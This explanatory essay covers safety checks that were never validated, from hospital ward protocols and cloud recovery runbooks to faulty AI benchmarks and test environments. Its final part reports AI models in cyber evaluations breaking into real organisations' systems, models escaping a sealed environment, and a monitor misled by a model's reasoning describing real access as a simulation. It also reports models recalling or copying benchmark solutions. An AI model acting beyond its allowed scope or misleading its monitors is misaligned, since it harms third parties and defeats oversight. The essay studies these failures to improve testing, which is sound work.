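- On an orthopaedic ward, some nurses had been phoning the pharmacy to ask about deliveries because they did not know that the patient's file contained the answer. They began looking there instead.

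The last of these was a change in practice, and the written protocol may have needed no revision. Five other wards only proposed changes. One had been passing on its working arrangements by word of mouth because its protocol was out of date, and it planned to introduce a new one. Another wanted to remind physicians to start the discharge procedure at least four hours before the patient left. The ninth ward proposed no changes because its staff were satisfied with how they worked.

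The results are modest, and no one knows whether patients benefited. The researchers had planned a randomised design to measure the effect on safety, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to abandon it. They could not follow up the proposals or observe work on the wards. Lack of time and motivation also limited what the teams did, and only one ward filled in the action plan. Discussions went better when nurses, physicians and pharmacy staff took part together, presumably because many of the problems arose when one group was waiting for another.

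Interviews are also a poor way to find false records, since people may not volunteer that they tick boxes for checks they skip. In Roland's account of a FRAM study in general practice, though, interviews revealed that clinicians were relying on a safeguard that did not exist. They trusted the administrative staff to recognise the sickest patients and direct them to care, but the staff had not been trained to do this and did not think they could.

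The same kind of analysis could help with the surgical checklist. At the children's hospital that ECRI describes, people expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had specified the surgeon's role. A surgical team that filled in the six headings for the time-out would have had to write down who starts it and who must be in the room. If the surgeon often arrives late, the hospital may need to change the schedule or let someone else lead the time-out.

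## Cloud recovery instructions not tried at full scale

Surgical teams go through their checklist at every operation, so an observer can soon see it in use. Some runbooks at cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet, are for emergencies that may not happen for years. By the time staff need these instructions, the system may be many times larger than when anyone last tried them.

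### The S3 outage of 28 February 2017

Amazon's S3 service stores files for other companies' websites and apps. On the morning of the outage, the S3 team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was investigating why the billing system in its Northern Virginia region was slow. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers that supported billing. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

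The extra servers supported two other subsystems. One, the index, records where every stored object is, and S3 can't read, list, store or delete anything without it. The other finds space for new objects and needs the index to work. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

| Pacific time | Time since the command | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9.37 am | 0 h 00 min | Team member runs the command |
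| 12.26 pm | 2 h 49 min | Index begins to handle requests to read, list and delete |
| 1.18 pm | 3 h 41 min | Index fully recovers |
| 1.54 pm | 4 h 17 min | Storage of new objects recovers, and S3 works normally |

The typo that King (2017) blamed in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* set off the outage, but two latent errors prolonged it. The tool for removing servers had no lower limit, so it would remove servers that a subsystem needed to keep running. The team also relied on an outdated assumption about how long a restart would take. AWS had routinely removed and replaced servers since the launch of S3, but it had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions "for many years". S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, and restarting it and checking the metadata took longer than the team expected.

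With a lower limit, the tool would have refused the command and customers would have noticed nothing. The typo would have caused only a short outage if the servers had restarted quickly. The limit would not have helped if a power failure had taken out the same servers, because the restart would have been just as slow. Telling staff to type more carefully would have corrected neither the tool's limit nor the slow restart.

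Estimates of restart time can go out of date quickly. Suppose a restart takes 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent checking metadata, and the amount of metadata doubles every year. After four years, a restart would take about four hours. Even if the team has removed many servers without trouble, it has no experience of a full restart at the new size.

AWS announced several corrections:

- It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before any subsystem fell below its minimum capacity.
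- It began auditing its other tools for similar safeguards.
- It brought forward work to divide the index into smaller parts, called cells. A failure in one cell affects fewer customers, and engineers can test its recovery thoroughly.
- It changed the console behind its public status page to run in several regions. For the first two hours, staff could not update the status of individual services because the console itself depended on S3.

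Other companies' recovery tools have had the same weakness as the status page. In July 2026, preparations for a repair cut the connection between a Microsoft datacentre and the wider network. The automated rollback system detected the failure but needed that connection to reverse it, according to the Microsoft review quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). Reviewers need to check whether each tool in a runbook would still work during the failure the runbook covers, as with the radios and lighting at the Robinson nuclear plant.

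### GitLab's four ways to recover a database

Four weeks before the S3 outage, GitLab.com, a site where programmers store code and manage projects, lost part of its main database. The site had a primary database and a secondary one that continuously copied it. On 31 January 2017, heavy load made the secondary fall so far behind that engineers had to rebuild it by hand, erasing its data and copying everything again from the primary.

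GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the copying program appeared to hang. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which was normal, but neither GitLab's runbooks nor the program's official documentation made that clear. The colleague who could have explained it was not around. An engineer suspected that leftover files were causing the trouble and went to erase the data directory again, but erased the one on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

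GitLab had four procedures that might have brought the data back.

| Procedure | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup file sent to online storage | The storage was empty |
| Daily snapshot of the database disk, used to fill a test system | The latest was almost 24 hours old |
| Daily disk snapshot by the hosting provider | Nobody had switched it on for the database servers |
| Continuous copying to the secondary | The engineers had already erased the secondary |

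The daily backup had failed because nobody had checked that the backup program's version matched the database's, which was 9.6. GitLab's software chose the program's version by looking at the database files on the same machine. The backup ran on a different server with no database files, so the software defaulted to version 9.2, and the program stopped with an error.

The backup job sent an email each time it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. To the staff, a failed backup looked the same as a successful one. A safer alarm goes off when there is no sign of success. For example, a separate program could check every morning for a new backup of a plausible size and alert someone if it found none. This would have caught the empty storage whatever the cause.

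GitLab had not enabled the hosting provider's snapshots because it assumed its other backups were enough. The snapshots would have been a poor substitute anyway, since restoring one could take days and had once taken more than a week.

GitLab restored the site from an extra snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken by hand about six hours before the accident, to prepare for an unrelated test. The company lost around six hours of changes to the database, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the extra snapshot, it would have lost almost a day of changes. The code was stored separately and survived.

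The site was down for about 18 hours, mainly because the snapshot was on cheap, slow disks. The disks could transfer roughly 60 megabits a second, or 27 gigabytes an hour, so copying even 300 gigabytes would have taken at least 11 hours. The procedure that filled the test system also deleted the webhooks, which are settings for sending automatic messages to other systems, so the engineers had to recover them separately.

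### Restoring a backup to find out whether it works

The only way to validate a backup procedure is to restore the database from the backup files. A nightly backup job can succeed for years without anyone learning whether that would work.

Looking in GitLab's storage would have shown that the daily backups were missing, but only a trial restore of the snapshots would have revealed the missing webhooks and the slow disks. In a proper test, someone loads the backup onto a spare server, compares it with the live data, tries to use it and times the whole job. Preferably, that person doesn't normally do the work and has only the runbook to go by.

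The result of a successful restore test also goes out of date, because a software upgrade can break the next backup. Suppose something breaks a backup procedure about once every two years, at random, and the team repairs it as soon as a test fails. The procedure will then be broken about 2% of the time with monthly tests and about 21% of the time with yearly tests.

Nobody at GitLab had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. Afterwards, the company planned to automate restore tests, monitor the backups, take hourly snapshots and put someone in charge of protecting the data. It also planned to make clearer which server an engineer was working on. GitLab chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, because that would have prevented only a few kinds of data loss. This seems right, although AWS's lower limit shows that a well-placed block can also be useful.

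### Causing failures on purpose

Restoring one database involves one team, but if a company loses a whole datacentre, many teams have to follow their runbooks at once, and some of those runbooks depend on others. Google has rehearsed such failures since 2006 through Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Planned failure exercises are also called game days. SFU's *Game Days* (2014), a set of university course notes, explains how they complement routine tests of single components. Two services might each switch to their backups successfully when tested alone, but a game day checks whether they can do so together. Overlap testing at nuclear plants addresses a similar weakness in testing parts separately.

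Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) reports that when the programme began, teams only had to write safe tests of their own services, and some of these tests were not very useful. The first major outage Google tested was the loss of its source code management servers, which exposed several critical functions that had no copy elsewhere.

After fixing those problems, Google simulated an earthquake near its California headquarters by shutting down a datacentre and disconnecting the head office. Some teams had planned to move their services from the datacentre to their desktop computers, which the exercise had also cut off. The outage disrupted the login system and locked most teams out of those computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but redirecting them required a system that was down.

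Google keeps key experts and managers out of these exercises so that the people left have to rely on the written instructions. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. Staff at a datacentre running on generators needed a large amount of diesel but did not know where to find the procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

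A reviewer at a desk might have noticed the 40-caller limit, but probably not that hardly anyone could find the plan.

### When a test causes an outage

These exercises can cause the outages they are meant to prevent, and Google's have done so. Krishnan acknowledges that some have cost the company revenue. They also take up hundreds of employees' time for several days.

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers planned to block access to one database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use key systems. The engineers stopped the test at once, but their attempt to undo the change failed because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. They then used a method they had already tested to restore access to the backup copies of the database, and everything was working again within an hour. Google now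 requires thorough rollback tests before any exercise on that scale.

The hidden dependency existed before the test, and the engineers did not have to search for the cause because they knew what they had just changed. But a test can also harm customers for little benefit, because some hidden faults would never have caused trouble. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance each year of causing a ten-hour outage, which averages one hour a year. If a test triggers the fault, and the engineers end the outage within an hour and then fix the fault, the test will on average prevent as much downtime as it caused within a year. If the chance is only 1%, that takes ten years. It also takes ten years at 10% if the rollback fails and the test outage lasts ten hours.

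The objection is therefore a good reason to test the rollback first and keep the exercise small until it works. It doesn't rule out restoring a backup onto a spare server, because that puts customers at very little risk.

Google uses several safeguards. Experts from different teams review each test, which must come with a plan for reversing it. Engineers can run a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, though the copy's settings may differ from the real ones. During the exercise, a command centre monitors every test and can reverse any of them. Teams can exempt a service that they know would fail, but Google counts the exemption as a failure. Teams cannot skip a test by claiming that their service would pass.

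It also helps to write down the stop condition beforehand, so that nobody argues about it during an outage. A team might agree to stop if more than 1% of customers' requests fail for two minutes, and name the person who decides.

### October 2025: a recovery with no procedure

Late on 19 October 2025, AWS had another major outage in Northern Virginia. It began with DynamoDB, a database service, and DNS, the system that tells programs a service's network address. AWS used three independent copies of a program to update DynamoDB's addresses. Before applying a new list of addresses, each copy checked once that its list was newer than the one in use.

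According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy ran unusually slowly that night. The precondition was true when this copy checked it, but no longer true by the time the copy reached DynamoDB's main address in the region, because another copy had put a newer list in place. The slow copy overwrote that list with its old one. The faster copy then deleted old lists, including the one now in use, which left DynamoDB with no address.

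Engineers restored the addresses at 2.25 am, after a little over two and a half hours. But EC2, which rents out virtual computers, did not recover when DynamoDB did. EC2 can start a virtual computer only on a physical server for which its management software holds a lease, a claim that expires unless renewed. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again.

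A small test could easily miss this problem. Suppose the software can complete 1,000 leases a minute, divides its effort equally among all the waiting servers and abandons any attempt after five minutes. With 4,000 servers waiting, it finishes in four minutes. With 6,000, it needs six minutes, so every attempt expires and it makes no progress at all. (These numbers are also invented.)

AWS acknowledged that the situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". The engineers carefully tried several remedies. At 4.14 am, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management software. By 5.28 am, every server had a lease again. EC2 then had to work through a backlog of network settings and did not recover fully until the afternoon.

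The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticised AWS's account for not explaining why the recovery took so long. The missing procedure explains only part of the delay. Having one could have saved at most the 109 minutes between 2.25 and 4.14 am, plus whatever extra backlog built up in that time, in an event that lasted more than 14 hours.

To notice that this runbook was missing, reviewers would have had to start from the system, as the nuclear plants did with their drawings, rather than from the existing runbooks. AWS already tested EC2 at scale and promised to add tests of lease recovery. These will be useful if as many leases expire in the tests as in a real outage.

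### February 2026: a rollback that worked in a test region

An outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud service showed that a team can test a recovery step and still be surprised by its effects. On 2 February 2026, an automated security task wrongly blocked access to files that virtual computers need to start up. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) says engineers tested the rollback in a test region, where it worked, and then applied it region by region.

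The rollback restored access in the other regions too. But a great deal of blocked work then resumed at once and overwhelmed the service that gives programs their login credentials, first in the East US region. Programs automatically retried their failed requests, which added to the load, and the system redirected some of these retries to West US, where they overwhelmed the same service. Engineers added capacity twice, but this didn't solve the problem. They eventually removed all traffic from the service, repaired it and let requests back in gradually. This second problem lasted about six hours, roughly as long as the first.

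The test region presumably had no comparable backlog, so the trial showed only that the rollback would restore access. Microsoft said afterwards that it would "exercise and optimize the rollback". A realistic exercise would need a large queue of blocked requests that all retry when access returns. The runbook could also have engineers restore access in small portions and wait for the load to settle after each.

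## AI benchmarks whose checked tasks proved broken

Microsoft's rollback passed its trial but then caused trouble in the real system. Tests of AI models can also make the opposite error, failing a model that has done the job correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often use the same benchmark for years and publish each new model's score, so one faulty task can distort the results of dozens of models.

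SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well a model can repair software. Its problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and each one has a reference solution, the change that fixed the fault in real life. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out how the scoring works:

- The model receives the report of the fault and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
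- It writes a change to the code.
- A computer applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should go on passing, which shows that the change hasn't damaged anything else.
- The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests normally come from the same change as the reference solution, so the reference solution passes them. This is little evidence that another working solution would also pass.

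### What three reviewers per problem missed

In 2024, OpenAI already knew that some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct fixes and that some problem descriptions were too vague. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It published these that August as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were to blame, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had serious faults.

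| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept only one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for something the description didn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

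The 59.4% error rate covers only the 138 problems OpenAI checked, which make up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose them because a model often failed them. If the other 362 were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4% (82/500). It could be higher, because choosing problems this way tends to miss tests that are too lenient. When a problem's tests accept a wrong fix, the model appears to have solved it.

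The 2024 reviewers had looked for the same kinds of fault. They may have missed so many because an overly strict test can look reasonable next to the solution it was written for. The fault is much easier to see after the test has rejected a different solution that works.

### Why the faults surfaced late

Weak models fail so many sound problems that the faulty ones are hard to notice. Suppose a model always fails the 82 faulty problems. If it also fails many sound ones, the faulty problems make up only a small share of its failures.

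| Score on the 500 problems | Problems failed | Share of failures due to faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 27% |
| 60% | 200 | 41% |
| 80% | 100 | 82% |

A developer who checked ten random failures would find about three faulty problems when the model scored 40% and about eight when it scored 80%, even though the total number of faulty problems stayed the same. The model could never score more than 83.6%, so its progress would also appear to stall just above 80%.

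Real models don't always fail the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Even if all 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, the other 51 could still account for half of the failures of a model that scores 80%.

Those 31 successes were themselves suspect. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced the parameter, so the release notes were probably in its training data.

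OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

Strict tests lower scores and exposure to the tasks in training raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Together they also favour the wrong models, because a model that remembers the original function name passes, while one that works out its own correct solution may fail.

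### The replacement had faults too

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark made by the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its advice, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

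An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken (34.1% of the 731).

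The engineers sensibly formed an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. But if they knew the filter had flagged every task they were reviewing, they may have been more inclined to find fault. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the audit may have missed some broken ones. Mixing unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would have helped with both problems.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit, which covered the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure but doesn't contradict it, because a task can be broken without being unsolvable, for example if its tests accept an incomplete fix.

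OpenAI did not publish corrected scores, but the existing ones show that models passed many of the broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105.

Lenient tests can explain only some of these passes. The agent review found lenient tests in about 30 tasks, and the engineers found them in about 69. For the rest, the models may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the solution, or the auditors may have been too harsh. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects'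 records of past changes. It is therefore unclear whether a corrected benchmark would give higher or lower scores.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, corrected its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's blog.

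Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found faults in two of the hardest problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, a strong model. Five versions of OpenAI's models should have received credit for one or both. When models got nearly everything wrong, a disagreement with the answer key would have been weak evidence of a fault in the problem.

Epoch AI later used AI to help review the whole benchmark. By 11 May 2026, this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The organisation believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before changing any scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

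| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Scores then rose "across the board" but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old version had therefore ranked the models reasonably well by mathematical ability but understated how good they were.

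The size of the rise is less certain. Digital Applied says GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of this to the corrections. But the two scores come from different times, and the corrections could barely explain the whole difference. Leaving out the two public problems, 35% of the original 48 is about 17 correct answers, and 72.5% of the remaining 41 is about 30. Even if the model had been right about all 12 corrected problems and none of its original 17 had been removed, it would have had only 29 correct answers.

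Any remaining faults now matter more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, which leaves about five problems unsolved. If one of them is faulty, it accounts for about a fifth of the model's failures.

### A mistake in the calculation

A score can also be wrong when every task is sound. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

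chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. METR fits h and β to the model's results.

Until March 2026, METR's code also penalised large values of β. This technique, called regularisation, can keep a curve from fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their 50% point depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

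For example, suppose a model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks. Solving the formula for h gives

h = 3 × 4^(1/β)

Lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises the time horizon from 12 hours to 14 hours, although the model's results are the same.

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026 and recorded the change in the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR reported the error itself but did not say who had noticed it or how.

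Reviewing the tasks one by one would not have exposed this fault. A better check is to invent results for an imaginary model with a time horizon of 12 hours, run them through the code, and see whether it returns 12 hours. METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders can run this check too.

The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR says the true value could often be half or double the estimate, mainly because the result depends so much on which tasks are in the set. Failures on a few broken short tasks could also make a strong model look more capable than it is. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the curve steeper.

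### Ways to find broken tasks

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores anything. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands.) Zhu and colleagues report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, so the right response is to leave the booking unchanged, which is also what a do-nothing agent does.

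The same check would have found nothing wrong with SWE-bench, because some of its tests always fail on unchanged code. The check detects tests that are too lenient, but most known faults in SWE-bench Verified were overly strict tests.

Reading a model's logs can expose both kinds of fault. The missing "get_annotation" function, for instance, produces an error message that names it. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and staff to flag runs in which a model may have gained credit by a trick. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. A reviewer should sample both failed and successful runs, because reading only failures will mostly turn up reasons to raise scores, and reading only successes will mostly turn up reasons to lower them.

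The most convincing check is to have people solve the tasks with only the information the model gets, and then run the hidden tests on their solutions. If a task's tests reject three out of four correct solutions, one engineer's correct solution has a 25% chance of passing and leaving the fault hidden, but three independent correct solutions have only a 1.6% chance of all passing (0.25³). Having people solve the tasks is a form of validation, whereas reading a task beside its reference solution is closer to verification.

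Solving tasks by hand is expensive, especially for the long tasks that matter most for strong models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the organisation had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. It makes sense to start with the tasks that several strong models fail and add a random sample of the rest.

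Zhu and colleagues combined checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They found that faults in benchmark design could make agents' performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, they reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%. This is useful evidence that the checklist finds real faults, although it covers only one benchmark and comes from the people who wrote the checklist. As with the surgical checklist, a tick beside "tests accept all correct solutions" is weak evidence unless someone has recorded which solutions they tried.

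### When the auditor's own models are being scored

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, so it had an interest in the results. An audit can favour the auditor even if every judgement is fair. Suppose two models each pass 80 of 100 tasks but fail different ones, and half of each model's failures are due to faulty tests. If the first model's developer examines only that model's failures and removes the ten faulty tasks, the first model's score rises to 80/90, or 89%. The other model passed those ten tasks, so its score drops to 70/90, or 78%.

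OpenAI chose the 138 problems based on where its own o3 model performed poorly, which creates this kind of bias. But it stopped reporting the benchmark instead of using the audit to recalculate scores. It also published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had been exposed to some of the answers, and later retracted its own advice about SWE-bench Pro. Neither action looks like an attempt to make its models look better, but a company could still benefit from retiring a benchmark on which its rivals were doing well.

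Epoch AI does not have that conflict over its own models' scores, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a larger share of the withheld problems (10 of 20) than of those OpenAI could see (5 of 28), so there was no sign that access had helped it.

A developer's audit would be easier to trust if it drew tasks from the failures of several companies' models and published a verdict and reason for each task. Other developers could then check the verdicts on tasks their own models had passed, since they would have the most to lose if those verdicts were wrong.

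## AI test and training environments that differed from their specification

Even when every task in a test is sound, the machines may not be set up the way the instructions describe. Researchers test a model in an evaluation environment, which includes the tasks, the instructions, and the computers and tools the model can use. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that it had been telling models in some tests that they had no internet access when they did. Earlier that year, it had found that part of its training system was breaking one of its own rules. In both cases the company had described in writing how the environment worked, but apparently nobody had checked the environment itself.

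### An internet connection that wasn't supposed to exist

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills before releasing them, and outside companies build some of the tests. In exercises built by one of these companies, Irregular, a model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional organisation's network. Anthropic's prompt told the models that this was a simulation without internet access. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on, and neither knew. As a result, several models got into the computer systems of real organisations.

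Anthropic went looking only after a competitor had reported trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident, which Anthropic's first review missed |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that the first review found |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
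| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its past tests and stops all hacking evaluations |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and starts contacting the organisations affected |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |
| 9 September | It reports the January incident |

The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

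Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure the risk of running such a test with the internet open, because the 141,006 runs were counted on the basis that access seemed possible, without knowing whether the connection was open. If, hypothetically, only 600 of them had an open connection, the rate would be one in 100.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi mainly objects that Anthropic noticed none of these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look, although it had argued that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He mistakenly treats all 141,006 runs as having had open access, but his objection doesn't depend on that number. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews after the tests, on only a sample of transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did). The two organisations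 that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

### A precondition in the prompt

Anthropic wanted to know what these models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its released products. This was safe only if the test environment had no internet connection, and saying so in the prompt did not ensure it.

To check that the test machine was isolated from outside networks, somebody would have had to try to reach an outside address from it and confirm that the attempt failed. The low-voltage blocks on pumps at nuclear plants needed the same kind of test.

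The gap was easy to miss because Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment. Each company could have done its part correctly, as it understood the arrangement, without anyone testing whether the prompt matched the environment. Responsibility was divided in a similar way at Fermi 2, where separate procedures covered the two ends of a circuit.

A single connection attempt would not reliably have exposed the fault. In one exercise, the test machine had direct internet access, so the attempt would have succeeded and revealed the problem. In another, the model got through using login details it found during the exercise, and a simple attempt from its starting machine might well have failed.

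The false statement probably made matters worse, because a model told that it has no internet access has some reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the simulation, especially since these exercises often include realistic details. In one exercise, the invented company also shared its name with a real website, which a reviewer could have discovered in a minute by looking up the name.

### Anthropic's rules for running an evaluation

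Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and Anthropic follows them too. Each of the four main rules corresponds to something that had gone wrong.

| Rule | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated | The internet was open and neither company knew |
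| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models that could not reach the intended target looked for others |
| State the scope as an instruction | The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits |
| Monitor the run live and stop it if the model goes out of scope | Runs went on for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work |

By default, the environment's only outside connection should be the one to the model itself. Evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to get out, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. Checking the settings would not have caught the problem at OpenAI, where the environment was sealed as intended and the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

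The rule about solvable tasks is sensible, but it would not have prevented the January incident. The target was working when that test began, but the model then accidentally gave it a network address that conflicted with another machine's and could no longer reach it. A check before the test would have passed, and its result would then have become outdated, as happened with a check in Amazon's 2025 outage.

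The model recognised that it could no longer complete the task. It tried eight times to abandon the task, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's testing software. None of the four rules covers this. An evaluator could easily add a check by starting a run, having the model give the command to stop, and seeing whether the run ends.

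### Does it matter how the prompt puts it?

Anthropic wants prompts to use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if a model finds that it does have access, whereas the second would be false and give it no guidance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some evidence that the distinction matters. The researchers replayed moments from the runs, with the text altered, and observed what the model did next. One set of replays used the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website.

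| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Statements about permission made a large difference, but evidence about the nature of the site made almost none. However, the replays started in the middle of a run, whereas a new prompt would state the scope at the start.

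Instructions seem to lose their effect as a run goes on, which could be a serious weakness in an environment that relies on them to set the scope. In replays of a run by the model Claude Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier (a turn is one step of reasoning and action). The run had more than 1,800 actions, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on a sentence at the top. Repeating the scope during the run might help, but the environment should still be sealed.

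Live monitoring is weaker if the monitor relies on the model's account of events. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 run with one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor relied on that description. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

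A network log is better evidence here because it records a connection to an outside address whatever the model writes. Anthropic's rules call for monitoring network activity as well as reasoning and actions. The company reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so the result is less informative about other kinds of problem.

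### Operational failure or misalignment?

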